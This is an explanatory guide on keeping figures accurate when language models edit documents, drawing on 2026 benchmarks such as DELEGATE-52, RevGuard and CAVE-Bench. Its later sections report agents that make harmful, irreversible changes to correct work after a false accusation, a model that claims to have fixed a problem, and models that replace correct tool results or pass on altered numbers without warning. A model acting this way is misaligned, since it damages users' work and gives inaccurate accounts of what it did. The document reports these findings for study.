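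Better recall leaves fewer errors in the text but hardly improves precision. Flags become more trustworthy when the checker raises fewer false alarms, which was the purpose of the second run in *To Err Is Human*. The number of errors in the draft affects precision even more. The same checker's flags are right 72% of the time on a careless manuscript and 10% of the time on a nearly perfect one. The 83.2% precision that Bianchi and colleagues measured therefore partly reflects how many mistakes the papers contained, and an editor with a cleaner text should expect lower precision.

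### Why "no errors found" is weak evidence

Suppose half of the manuscripts that reach an editor contain one serious numerical error, and the checker never raises a false alarm. With 60% recall, 70 manuscripts in 100 come back clean, and 20 of those still contain an error. A clean result therefore lowers the chance of an error from 50% to 29%. With the 22.2% recall of the models in Alharbi's test, it lowers the chance only to 44%.

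A model can also miss an error on one reading and find it on another. *FLAWS* kept only the GPT-5-inserted errors that a fresh copy of GPT-5 failed to locate, even when told that a claim in the paper had been broken. In the main test, GPT-5 found 31% of those same errors, though Xi and colleagues scored that test more leniently, which may explain part of the difference.

An empty list may also mean that the check never finished. In Ozaki's experiment, 12 of the 62 runs detected none of the 40 violations. Some used their whole token allowance on reasoning, some ran out of time, and others returned output that the scoring program couldn't use. If software reports a failed run as an empty list, the editor sees the same result as for a manuscript with no errors.

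A thorough check of a manuscript against itself can't catch an error that is consistent throughout. If the author miscopied last year's budget as £46.8m and worked out every percentage from it, the totals and percentages will agree. Searching for each number would also miss a real result attached to the wrong thing, the kind of error that *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes as most important in papers written by AI research agents.

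A list of what the model compared, such as each total with its parts and their sum, is more useful than "no errors found". The editor can redo two or three of the sums and see which tables the model didn't check.

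## Editing a document without changing its numbers

When an editor pastes a whole document into a chatbot to get one clumsy paragraph reworded, the model often returns the whole document. It writes out every figure again and could change any of them by mistake.

### Full rewrites and bounded edits

A model regenerates the entire text in a full rewrite, but in a bounded edit it rewrites only a marked passage and the rest stays unchanged.

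Suppose the council's budget report contains 200 figures and each has a 99.9% chance of staying the same in a rewrite. The chance that all 200 stay the same is 0.999²⁰⁰, or 82%. After five rewrites, it is 37%. If the editor instead has the model reword only five paragraphs with four figures each, the chance is 98%.

A strong model rarely miscopies a digit, so most of the risk is that its rewording can round a figure or drop it. Models also reword a lot. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares people's and models' revisions of the same essays by measuring how much the mix of words changed from the first draft. People's revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. GPT-5 mini's changes were nearly three times as large, and many of its essays scored above 0.7.

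Asking a model to change only what is necessary helps. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures how much models change code beyond what a fix needs. An explicit instruction to edit minimally cut the excess by almost half for GPT-5.5 and by about a fifth for Claude Opus 4.7, and slightly more of their fixes worked. Both models still changed more than they had to.

Mistakes are also harder to spot in a full rewrite. In *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026), four models reviewed the same change of meaning, once on its own and once within a broader rewrite. Wrong approvals were 23 to 60 percentage points more common in the rewrite. DeepSeek rejected a change from "often" to "always" on its own, but approved it as minor in the rewrite. With a checklist, three of the models wrongly approved at most one rewrite each, though Gemma still wrongly approved 19 of 80. The reviewers were all models,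 but people probably have similar trouble spotting one important change among fifty harmless ones.

How software applies a limited edit also matters. *Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (2026) reports a test of 83 small changes to configuration files, each repeated five times. When Claude Sonnet returned the whole file, 97.6% of the edits were correct, but on six tasks the same request produced a correct file on some runs and a damaged one on others. Another model got only 2.4% right because it reformatted everything. When the models were asked for a diff, a formatted list of lines to remove and add, they failed at least 98% of the time. The paper proposes having the model specify the change and an ordinary program make it. An editor can do much the same by asking for only the new paragraph and pasting it in.

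### DELEGATE-52: an edit followed by its reversal

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures what happens when models edit a document repeatedly. Microsoft Research released its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, in April 2026. It has 310 test cases across 52 professional domains, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. Each test case contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, usually 5 to 10 editing tasks, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related material that the tasks don't need.

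One of the documents is the accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. In one task, the model splits the ledger into a separate file for each expense category, and in the reverse task it merges the files back into one ledger in date order. Other tasks include converting the amounts to euros and changing the ledger to another accounting format.

Because every task has a reverse, the researchers don't need a correct version of the split ledger. If s is the original document, the model M first applies the forward instruction and then the backward one:

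ŝ = M(M(s, forward), backward)

A perfect model would return the original document, so the score is the similarity between the original, s, and the returned version, ŝ. Each instruction goes to the model in a new session, so it can't look back at the original. A full run has ten of these round trips, or 20 interactions, and each starts from the previous one's result.

Some edits lose information even when the model makes no mistake. At €0.85 to the dollar, $12.50 becomes €10.63, which converts back to $12.51. Laban and colleagues therefore designed the tasks to be reversible, often by having the model record what would otherwise be lost, such as the original section order, in a separate file.

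A program written for the document's domain scores it by splitting it into parts and comparing them with those of the original. A recipe's score is 40% ingredients, 40% steps and 20% tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't.

The table shows the average scores of seven of the 19 models.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
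| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7 | 74.4 | 66.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT 4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

On average, the three best models lost about 25%, and all 19 models lost about 50%. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two interactions but were nearly 16 points apart after 20, so a short trial is a poor predictor of how a model will perform on a long job.

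The researchers called a model ready for a domain if it still scored at least 98 at the end. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready for 11 of the 52 domains. Python code was the only domain for which most models were ready (17 of 19).

### Where the losses came from

Round trips that lost 10 points or more caused at least 80% of the total loss for every model, so the damage was less gradual than the averages suggest. In most round trips, the strong models lost almost nothing. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one of these large failures, compared with 50% for Claude 4.6 Opus and 55% for GPT 5.4. After several clean rewrites, an editor therefore can't assume that the model's next one will be nearly clean.

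Laban and colleagues also split the lost points between missing and altered content. If the ledger comes back with 95 of its 100 entries and a score of 80, the missing entries account for 5 points of the loss and errors in the rest for 15. Deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. Damage from better models is therefore harder to see, because altered entries don't shorten the ledger as missing ones do.

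Scores were lower for longer documents, and the gap widened with more interactions. After two interactions, GPT 5.4 scored 97.3 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1 on documents of 10,000. After 20, it scored 91.4 and 59.9. Irrelevant material also lowered scores. GPT 5.4's final score was 71.5 with it and 77.8 without it.

The variety of tasks mattered even more. GPT 5.4 finished at 87 after repeating a single task and its reversal ten times, but at 67 when it rotated through different tasks on the same documents. Each new kind of edit seems to introduce its own errors.

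### Why the tools did not help

In another experiment, four GPT models worked with tools instead of returning the edited text directly. They could read, write and delete files and run Python code. All four did worse with the tools, by about 6 points on average, even though a program can move a ledger entry without retyping it. GPT 5.4 fell from 71.5 to 68.3, and GPT 4.1 from 49.5 to 40.4.

The models had no tool for replacing a marked passage, so changing a line without code meant rewriting the whole file. GPT 4.1 worked this way in 75% of cases. GPT 5.4 used code alone in 45% of cases, and having tools hurt its results less. With tools, the models also had to read two to five times as much text. The experiment shows that a basic set of tools doesn't make a rewrite safe, but it didn't test edits limited to a marked passage.

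### What the scores mean for copyediting

DELEGATE-52 scores are a poor estimate of the damage from a light copyedit. The benchmark's tasks are heavy restructurings, such as splitting, sorting and reclassifying, and it leaves out stylistic rewriting because an edit like "improve the wording" can't be exactly reversed. In single round trips with GPT 5.2, tasks that needed one type of operation scored 94.0% on average, while those that needed five scored 82.6%. Splitting and merging did the most harm, and local changes to text did less.

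The score falls for missing entries, misplaced sections and broken formats as well as altered figures, so Gemini's final 80.9 doesn't mean that 19% of the numbers were wrong. With GPT 5.2, documents that contained more numbers lost slightly less, and ordinary prose lost more.

*Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Microsoft Research, May 2026), by the same three researchers, describes the benchmark as a stress test and says that commercial systems can reduce the damage with verification steps and specialised tools. That is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems and the post gives no measurements of them.

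The newest model tested dates from March 2026. The scores of OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months before that, so models released since then probably score higher. They may still lose most of their points to rare, large failures, since the stronger models in the test did so even though they had fewer such failures.

### PatchWrite: keeping an edit only if it passes checks

Several systems from 2026 limit what a model can change. *PatchWrite* (Yang, 2026) describes one for scientific papers. The model sees the text with numbered lines and proposes a replacement for one block of at most 40 lines. A program keeps the edit only if the file still compiles into a PDF, every experimental result appears in the experiment log, and every citation is already known. Otherwise, the program restores the last version that passed.

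Yang planted eight kinds of fault in 24 short manuscripts and compared scripted repairs. Rewriting the whole block fixed the fault but changed an unrelated "12 layers" to "16 layers" in all 192 cases. PatchWrite preserved the "12" in all 192. The altered papers still compiled, so the checks on form would not have detected the change. Yang wrote the rewriting script to make that change, so the test doesn't show how often a model would make one like it.

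In a second test, which used real models, PatchWrite accepted 75% of the edits proposed by Qwen3.7-plus. All the rejected edits were attempts to delete a line by replacing it with nothing, which the format doesn't allow. After Yang added a sentence explaining the workaround, PatchWrite accepted every edit, although only 84.9% passed a strict check that the fault was gone. It accepted 87.5% of Kimi K2.6's edits.

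Like searching a source for a figure, the number check can miss a number used in the wrong place. One planted fault swapped a paper's accuracy, 91.4, with the 68.2 of an older method used for comparison. The check can't detect the swap because both numbers are in the log. PatchWrite also accepted an edit in which a model replaced an invented citation with a real but wrong one.

The check does catch figures with no source. In the logs of Solus, a writing platform that uses PatchWrite and employs Yang, 45 of 157 checks found a table with a number missing from the experiment log. Some of these may be false alarms, because a log can be incomplete. PatchWrite also has an odd fallback of rewriting the whole section if an edit fails. An editor should keep the original instead.

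### RevGuard: agreeing the scope in advance

RevGuard limits each edit to what the user's instruction requires, whereas PatchWrite limits the edit's length. In *REVGUARD* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model turns the instruction into a contract, which a second model can review. The contract lists the files the editing model may change, the maximum number of changed lines, and passages that must not change. If the user asks for a new paper title, the contract might allow two changed lines in one file and protect the author's name. An ordinary program enforces the contract, which the editing model can't loosen after drafting a change. The program also won't save the edit if someone else has changed the file in the meantime.

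In the main test, the researchers planted a fault in each of 144 editing runs. RevGuard saved none of the faults, and 136 runs made the requested edit. A larger test compared RevGuard with other methods on 30 tasks, using three editing models.

| Method | Successful edits | Planted faults saved |
|---|---|---|
| Model returns the whole file | 8 of 179 | 0 |
| Unguarded replacement of exact text | 46 of 180 | 132 |
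| Replacement tied to the file's content | 57 of 180 | 120 |
| Merging with Git | 53 of 180 | 123 |
| Contract | 161 of 180 | 0 |
| Contract reviewed by a second model | 151 of 180 | 0 |

Git, the standard program for combining different people's changes to the same files, merged 176 of the 180 edits without reporting a conflict, yet 123 planted faults got through. A clean merge shows only that the changes don't overlap. The review by a second model didn't raise the success rate, though it removed some unnecessary restrictions from the contracts.

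The researchers introduced the faults themselves, so the table shows how well each method blocks damage, not how often models cause it. The tests covered only small edits to files in LaTeX, a format for scientific documents, and did not check whether the text was true.

An editor could use protected passages to keep figures unchanged. But if the contract protects "£48.6m" and "£52.3m" separately, a sentence that swaps them still contains both and passes the check. Protecting the whole phrase "from £48.6m to £52.3m" prevents the swap, but it also means the editor can't reword that phrase.

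### Figures that depend on the edited passage

A bounded edit can leave related figures out of date when the editor does want to change a number. If the council raises the smallest department's allocation from £6.8m to £7.0m, the total becomes £52.5m, the rise £3.9m, the growth rate 8.0% and the largest department's share 40.8%. An edit confined to the sentence containing the £6.8m would leave the old values of those four figures elsewhere in the report.

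*EditPropBench* (2026) tests whether models update such dependent statements in scientific manuscripts. On 461 hard cases, where the dependent statement was only implied or freely worded, the five models scored between 14.8% and 70.5%. Find-and-replace scored zero because the researchers had excluded every case it could solve. It would also fail on the budget, since a search for "6.8" won't find "7.6%".

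LEDGER, a Microsoft system (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026), first uses a model to map which parts of a document refer to or rely on others. For each edit, it gives the editing model the target passage and the parts connected to it, then checks that references and terms still agree. Across six models and 1,900 test cases, the consistency score rose from 56.6% to 76.5%. The baseline models could read the whole document but change only the target section, so the gain came from better selection of context. Without the dependency map, the score was 62.5%.

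LEDGER scored only 54% when the edit moved or renumbered sections. Its consistency score covers cross-references, terminology and section numbering but not figures, so its value for a budget is untested. A growth rate depends on two totals much as a sentence depends on the table it cites, but someone would have to add a check that recalculates the rate.

The LEDGER paper itself contains a numerical error. Its main results give the whole-document method an overall pass rate of 41.0%, but a later table lists that rate as 67.1%, which is the method's edit-quality score from the neighbouring column.

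### Comparing the numbers before and after

For an edit that should change only the wording, an editor can use a simpler safeguard, a number comparison. It works on any two versions of a text, whichever model or person made the edit. The program takes four steps:

1. List every figure in each version, in order, with its sign, unit and scale. Include numbers written as words, such as "twelve" and "a third".
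2. Convert each figure to one notation, as when searching a source. Keep "percent" and "percentage points" as different units.
3. Align the two lists by finding the longest series of figures that occurs in the same order in both.
4. Report every figure outside that series as changed, missing, added or moved.

The third step stops one missing figure from making all the later ones look wrong. If a₁, a₂, … are the figures in the original and b₁, b₂, … those in the edited version, let L(i, j) be the length of the longest matching series among the first i and the first j. It is 0 when i or j is 0. Otherwise

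L(i, j) = L(i − 1, j − 1) + 1 if aᵢ = bⱼ

L(i, j) = the larger of L(i − 1, j) and L(i, j − 1) if not

Programs that compare two versions of a text file use the same idea on lines.

A cruder program could skip the alignment and check only that both versions contain the same figures, each the same number of times. The table compares this unordered method with the ordered one, using the original sentence "Spending rose 7.6%, from £48.6m to £52.3m."

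| Edited sentence | Is it right? | Unordered | Ordered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending rose 7.6%, from £48,600,000 to £52,300,000. | yes | passes | passes |
| Spending rose 7.6%, from £46.8m to £52.3m. | no | flagged | flagged |
| Spending rose 7.6%, from £52.3m to £48.6m. | no | passes | flagged |
| Spending rose from £48.6m to £52.3m, or 7.6%. | yes | passes | flagged |
| Spending rose nearly 8%, from £48.6m to £52.3m. | yes, but rounded | flagged | flagged |
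| Spending fell 7.6%, from £48.6m to £52.3m. | no | passes | passes |

In the third sentence, the model has swapped the "from" and "to" figures. The unordered method finds the same three amounts and passes the sentence. The ordered method can match only two of the three in sequence, so it flags one as moved. The fourth sentence is correct, but the ordered method flags it too, because it flags harmless changes of order as well as harmful ones. That false alarm takes seconds to dismiss, so the ordered method is the better choice.

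Neither method detects a change from "rose" to "fell", because the figures stay the same. The program can catch this if it also lists words of direction and groups them by meaning, so that "rose", "climbed" and "up" count as the same and "fell" counts as different. It should treat "more than", "less than" and "not" in a similar way. A word list still won't catch swapped names. If "Education receives £21.4m and housing £14.9m" becomes "Housing receives £21.4m and education £14.9m", the figures and words of direction are unchanged.

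Asking a model whether two versions mean the same thing is a poor substitute for the program. When Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 compare documents of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scores from their comparison programs. Models can also undo correct work when challenged.

Comparing the edited document with the original is easiest when the edit is confined to a marked passage. A program can check that everything outside the passage is identical, character for character, without interpreting any numbers. The editor then only has to read the few figures inside the passage and the words around them.

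## Calculators, second passes and confidence scores

Comparing the numbers before and after an edit shows that a figure changed, but not which version is right. Three common methods can make a model's figure more trustworthy. A calculator prevents arithmetic slips, a second pass can catch errors that vary from one attempt to the next, and a confidence score may show which figures to check first. All three can miss an error that the model makes every time, such as dividing by the wrong year's total.

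### From the sentence to the program and back

Suppose a reporter asks a model with a code interpreter how much the council's budget grew. The model writes a short Python program:

```
old = 48.6
new = 52.3
print((new - old) / old * 100)
```

When a model uses Python to calculate the percentage increase from 48.6 to 52.3, the interpreter prints 7.6131687... and the model writes "up 7.6%". Python gives 52.3 − 48.6 as 3.6999999999999957 instead of 3.7 because it stores decimals in binary. Rounding removes this difference, so the result is exact enough for any newspaper.

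The model still has to set up the calculation and report the result correctly. If it divides by `new` instead of `old`, the program runs without an error and prints 7.07. An interpreter doesn't check whether the formula fits the sentence, whereas mathematicians trust computer-checked proofs because a program checks every step.

In the addition test by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed accurate on long numbers when it could run code, because it usually wrote a short Python script to add them. Its remaining errors came from not running code or from miscopying the result.

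Researchers were already combining language models with code interpreters in 2023. In program-aided prompting, the method used by a system called PAL, the model writes its reasoning as code and an interpreter runs it. *Towards a Deterministic Math Solver for Clinical Language Models* (2026) applies this method to medicine by having the model turn a clinical formula into code, which a program with no built-in medical formulas then runs.

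The same paper cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT without tools got about a third of its answers wrong across 48 calculation tasks. In that study, task-specific calculators were more accurate than a code interpreter. This makes sense because the formula is already built in, so the model only has to choose the right calculator and fill in the inputs. For a budget, a spreadsheet with the growth formula already in place would serve the same purpose.

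### Tools on applied calculations

In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools help when a model has to find the inputs in a text. They used MedCalc-Bench, a set of 1,100 questions that each give a patient's notes and ask for a medical value, such as a risk score. Some models answered both with and without a simple calculator and a restricted code interpreter.

With tools, MiniMax M2 and Olmo 3 7B were among the models that improved most, OpenAI's gpt-oss models hardly changed, and some others got worse. The researchers also sorted the regressions (answers that got worse when the model had tools) by cause, and the table shows the main causes for four models.

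| Model | Regressions | Used no tool | Used tools but got a wrong answer | Changed a correct tool result | Unreadable answer format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 44 | 2.3% | 52.3% | 29.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 54 | 44.4% | 35.2% | 7.4% | 0% |
| GLM 4.7 | 219 | 23.7% | 24.7% | 0% | 46.6% |
| Granite 4.0H Small | 295 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 13 cases, Gemini received the correct value from a tool but submitted a different one. Almost all of Granite's regressions came from answering without the tools. Some regressions are probably due to chance, since a model that answers the same questions twice will get a few different ones wrong each time. The counts also leave out the questions that tools helped a model get right. The researchers' interface may have dropped GPT-5.1's reasoning between tool calls, which could have hurt its results.

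A calculator can't help much if arithmetic wasn't the main problem. *TPS-CalcBench* (2026) tests engineering calculations for the heat shields of hypersonic vehicles. A calculator raised the overall score by only 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for Claude Sonnet, and it didn't improve their choice of formula, which was the main weakness. A sheet of formulas helped a mid-tier model more, by 5.0 points. *MedMCP-Calc* (2026) reports that models rarely called tools or looked up a calculator's rules, and relied mostly on what they had learned in training. (Tools didn't help in DELEGATE-52 either, but its tasks were mostly editing.)

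### When the tool returns a wrong number

Models can also trust a tool too much. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, gave 14 models 300 arithmetic problems and a code interpreter, then secretly altered the interpreter's output. They multiplied or divided each printed number by

r = 1 + p/100

where p was between 1 and 100. At p = 10, a correct result of 7.61 becomes 8.37 or 6.92. In half of the problems, they also reversed the sign.

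On average, the models gave the altered number as their answer 35.5% of the time, and 33.5% of the time on problems they had solved correctly without the tool. The rate ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4 nano. In another version of the test, every altered number was more than double or less than half the correct value, and the models still gave it as their answer 24.5% of the time.

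These rates suggest what happens when the model's own program contains a mistake, because a mistyped input also produces a plausible wrong number. They don't show how often code leads to a wrong figure, since a working interpreter doesn't falsify its output. Prompts that told the models to verify results helped when the tool was wrong and barely affected accuracy when it was right. A rough estimate is often enough to catch a mistake. For example, if the model enters 46.8 for last year's budget, the calculator returns 11.8%, but a rise of less than 4 on a base of more than 48 can't be that large.

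### An adder inside the model

Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, avoids the tool call. Sah's program, released in November 2026, writes an exact arithmetic circuit into an existing model's weights, the numbers that training normally sets. The program calculates the new weights from formulas, so it needs no training examples. The circuit reads the digits of both numbers, adds, subtracts or multiplies them, and makes the model write the result. The model then continues the sentence as usual.

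Sah tested two small models on 1,200 problems with whole numbers of up to six digits. Adding the circuit raised the share of answers that began with the right number from 15.7% to 97.1% for IBM's Granite 4.2 3B, and from 47.3% to 99.5% for Qwen 3.5 4B. Fine-tuning the same models on 12,800 examples raised the share to only 42.2% and 61.7%. The circuit has less than 0.06% as many weights as the original model, and scores on general tests of reasoning and knowledge hardly changed.

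The circuit would be little use for the council's budget as printed. It stays inactive when the input contains decimals, commas, dollar signs or percentages, so it doesn't calculate 52.3 − 48.6. It could subtract 48600 from 52300 if someone first wrote both totals in thousands, but it can't divide, so it can't work out the growth rate. The model also still has to supply the right two numbers.

### Voting over repeated answers

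The simplest second pass is majority voting. The software asks the model the same question several times and keeps the most common answer. Suppose a model gets a percentage wrong one time in ten, at random. The chance that at least three out of five answers are wrong is

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086

The error rate falls from 10% to less than 1%. It falls further if the wrong answers differ from one another, because any one wrong answer then rarely appears more often than the right one.

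But suppose half of the errors come from a badly labelled table that leads the model to the wrong total every time. Voting removes nearly all the random errors but none of those caused by the table, leaving an error rate of about 5%. The vote on those questions may even be unanimous, because five answers from one model share the same training, prompt and source and so aren't independent.

### A second model as checker

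A second model may notice what the first one missed. If each checker misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, they miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% together. If they always miss the same errors, the second checker adds nothing and 30% still get through. For two checkers with the same miss rate m, the general formula is

share missed by both = m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

where ρ is the correlation between their misses, 0 if they are independent and 1 if they are identical. With a correlation of 0.5, two checkers that each miss 30% would together miss 19.5%.

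Two models trained on much the same text may find the same errors hard to spot, and a badly labelled table can mislead both. A different kind of checker should help more than a second model. In Ozaki's test, for example, a rule-based program and the best model each missed some of the 40 violations, but together they found them all.

A second checker also raises its own false alarms. For example, the manuscript with 200 figures, 4 of them wrong, might go through two independent checkers, each with 70% recall and a 3% false alarm rate.

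| Which flags the editor sees | Real flags | False flags | Precision | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One checker's | 2.8 | 5.9 | 32% | 1.2 |
| Those from either checker | 3.6 | 11.6 | 24% | 0.4 |
| Only those both checkers raise | 2.0 | 0.2 | 92% | 2.0 |

An editor who wants to find as many errors as possible should review every figure that either checker flagged. An editor with little time could start with the figures that both flagged, but these include only half of the errors. If the checkers always flag the same figures, the second and third rows match the first.

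### Correct work under a false accusation

A second pass can also make a text worse. A user who writes "your total is wrong, please fix it" has told the model what error to find. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, studied what happens when such a message is false. Their benchmark, CAVE-Bench, was released in September 2026 and has 365 tasks for agents, which are models that can use tools and change files. Each scored run starts from work known to be correct. The agent then receives a message that wrongly attributes a problem to that work, without saying what to change.

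The files contain evidence that supports the work, but the facts that would disprove the accusation are in a system the agent can't reach. The agent should therefore leave the work alone and ask for more information. The researchers measured damage by running a fixed set of events, such as connections to a website, after the agent's changes and counting how many failed.

Across the 14 models, the share of runs in which a model damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax M2.7. It was 19.7% for Claude Opus 5 and 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In one task, a teammate complains that "your totals are coming out wrong" and blames a recent change to the code that handles money. Sonnet 5 replied that the fix the finance team wanted wasn't the right one, while the small Qwen-3.5-9B said it had fixed the issue.

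Weaker models tended to accept the blame and then make a harmful change, while stronger ones often made one even after finding evidence that their work was right. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, recognised that a website had no replacement security certificate but still removed the setting that kept its secure connections working. Having just checked the work didn't help either. The models used the available evidence less well on work they had just completed than on earlier work with saved evidence.

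Mao and colleagues tried three safeguards on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax M3. Without any safeguard, the two models damaged work in 41.9% of runs. Telling the agent not to undo verified work unless it had new evidence it could check reduced this to 13.2%. The most effective safeguard, a program that blocked irreversible changes when the agent seemed to be giving in to the accusation, reduced it to 10.8%.

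These rates probably overstate the danger for a sum, because the model can check it by adding the council's four allocations again. They are more relevant to an extracted figure whose source isn't in the context. All the accusations were false, so the results don't show how often the safeguards would make an agent reject a valid correction. A neutral request, such as "add up the four allocations and show the sum", avoids suggesting that the total is wrong.

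### What a confidence score should mean

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Among all the figures to which a model gives 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. In symbols,

P(correct | confidence = c) = c

for every level of confidence c. If only 80 of 100 such figures are correct, the model is overconfident by 10 percentage points.

Calibration alone doesn't help an editor find the errors. A model that gives 95% confidence to every figure and gets 95% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't separate the wrong figures from the right ones. Researchers measure that separation with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a lower confidence score than a randomly chosen right one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing,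 and 1 is perfect.

### Confidence in the wording of an answer

The easiest sign of confidence to get is how sure the answer sounds. The consumer organisation Which? asked chatbots a question about savings that wrongly gave the UK's annual ISA allowance as £25,000 instead of £20,000. ChatGPT answered confidently without pointing out the mistake.

A confident answer can also hide earlier doubts. Yang and colleagues found cases where a model questioned the altered result in its reasoning, and even stated the correct one, but still gave the user the wrong number. The models rarely warned the user about the conflict.

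Neither test had models state their confidence as a percentage, so the results show only that a confident tone is a poor guide to accuracy. A model generates the number in "95% sure" the same way it generates any other text. An editor would need to compare many such statements with the correct answers before relying on them.

### Token probabilities

The probabilities a model gives to possible tokens are another sign of confidence, though not every company makes them available. A common way to summarise them is entropy:

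H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th possible token. Suppose a model has written "up 7." and must choose the next digit. If it gives 98% to "6" and 2% to "1", the entropy is 0.10. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the entropy is 0.69, and the figure deserves a check.

Low entropy doesn't prove the figure is right. If the model has already calculated 7.1% from the wrong total, it may copy that result into its answer with very low entropy. High entropy can be harmless, for example when "£3.7m" and "7.6%" are both correct and the model could write either.

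### Agreement between repeated answers

Repeated answers can also be used to measure confidence. In a method called semantic entropy, software groups the answers by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. If ten answers split into groups of six, three and one, the entropy is 0.90. If all ten fall into one group, the entropy is zero, even if they are all wrong.

In *From Tokens to Semantics*, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of signal at the bank BNY, using seven datasets and four models and usually collecting ten answers to each question. One dataset, Financial Summaries, consists of synthetic financial texts full of similar company names and nearby figures. In 99% of the cases where the model was wrong on this dataset, all its answers fell into one group, so semantic entropy gave no warning.

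The model may still have given different figures in these answers, because the software grouped answers if their overall meaning was similar enough, and "spending rose 7.6%" is very similar to "spending rose 7.1%". An editor who compares repeated answers should therefore compare the figures themselves.

The table gives the AUROC for GPT-5.4 on three of the datasets. The method in the middle column measures how similar the answers are without sorting them into groups.

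| Dataset | Agreement by group | Agreement by degree of similarity | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance and law questions | 0.507 | 0.538 | 0.721 |
| Financial Summaries | 0.492 | 0.750 | 0.560 |
| Handwritten cheques | 0.500 | 0.774 | 0.812 |

Token probabilities worked best on cheques, where one hard-to-read digit can change the amount. They worked best there even though OpenAI's service returned the probability of only one token at each step, which meant the score measured how much the model's confidence varied between answers. Token probabilities were much less useful on Financial Summaries, where the model often gave wrong details with high confidence.

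Measuring the degree of similarity worked better on Financial Summaries for GPT-5.4, but for GPT-4.1 mini it scored 0.468, slightly worse than guessing. A classifier that combined both kinds of signal was best or joint best in 11 of 26 comparisons, but it needs examples of right and wrong answers from the same kind of task. No method was best everywhere. With an AUROC of 0.75, a right answer still looks more doubtful than a wrong one about a quarter of the time. These scores can help an editor decide what to check first, but important figures still need checking even when they are scored as low-risk.

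### Answers that change from day to day

Comparing a chatbot's answers over time can also reveal inconsistency. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the UK fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed the answers to 22 questions on five criteria, including whether a chatbot gave materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways.

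Many of the answers were accurate, but in a handful of cases a chatbot was clearly inconsistent, and one abandoned a coherent answer. Some answers also presented old information as current, or missed a change to a policy or a number.

An answer can change for a good reason, such as a new source. In an analysis from August 2026, Full Fact found that chatbots' answers changed after it had published fact checks, though Grok corrected one error and introduced another. If a chatbot gives the council's budget as £48.6m on Sunday and £52.3m on Monday, the editor has to find out which year each figure belongs to. Matching answers can also be out of date, for example if the chatbot gives last year's £48.6m as this year's budget on both days.

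## Deciding which numerical edits to accept

A model that copyedits a budget story may propose dozens of changes, a few of which affect figures. For each of those few, an editor can accept the change, check it first, or keep the original figure, which is safe only if that figure was right.

A workable procedure has five steps:

1. Ask the model for bounded edits, so that every figure outside the marked passages stays as it was.
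2. Run a number comparison, which will also find changes that the model didn't mention.
3. Decide which type of edit each change is, and do the check for that type.
4. If the figure fails the check, or nobody can do the check before the deadline, keep the original and ask the writer.
5. After accepting a new value, update the figures that depend on it.

### Seven types of edit

| Edit | Likely error | Cheapest adequate check | Default |
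|---|---|---|---|
| Figure unchanged in a reworded sentence | the words now give it another year, owner or direction | number comparison, then read the words around the figure | accept |
| Typo corrected from a quoted source | the quoted line is from the wrong row or column, or doesn't exist | find the line in the source and read its heading | check |
| Recalculated total, with code shown | a missing or mistyped input | count the inputs and compare them with the source | check |
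| Converted unit | only the number or only the unit has changed, or the rate is wrong | convert back, and look up the rate | check |
| Changed rounding | lost precision, or a figure rounded twice | round the source figure once | reject unless someone asked for it |
| Comparison reworded | percent for percentage points, or the wrong base | redo the comparison from the two original figures | check |
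| New figure without a source | the model invented it or worked it out from something it invented | ask for the source | reject |

Most edits leave the figure alone and change the words around it. If the draft has "the largest department will receive £21.4m" and the model changes this to "the largest department spent £21.4m", comparing the numbers won't reveal a problem, but the edit has turned a plan into actual spending. The default is still to accept such edits, because most rewording is harmless and the editor is reading the sentence anyway.

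When a model quotes a source to support a correction, the editor should check that the quotation appears in the source, because the model may have made it up.

Code makes the addition reliable, but the list of numbers it adds can still be wrong. A program that leaves out the £9.2m department runs without an error and prints 43.1. There should be four inputs, one for each department, and counting them takes a few seconds.

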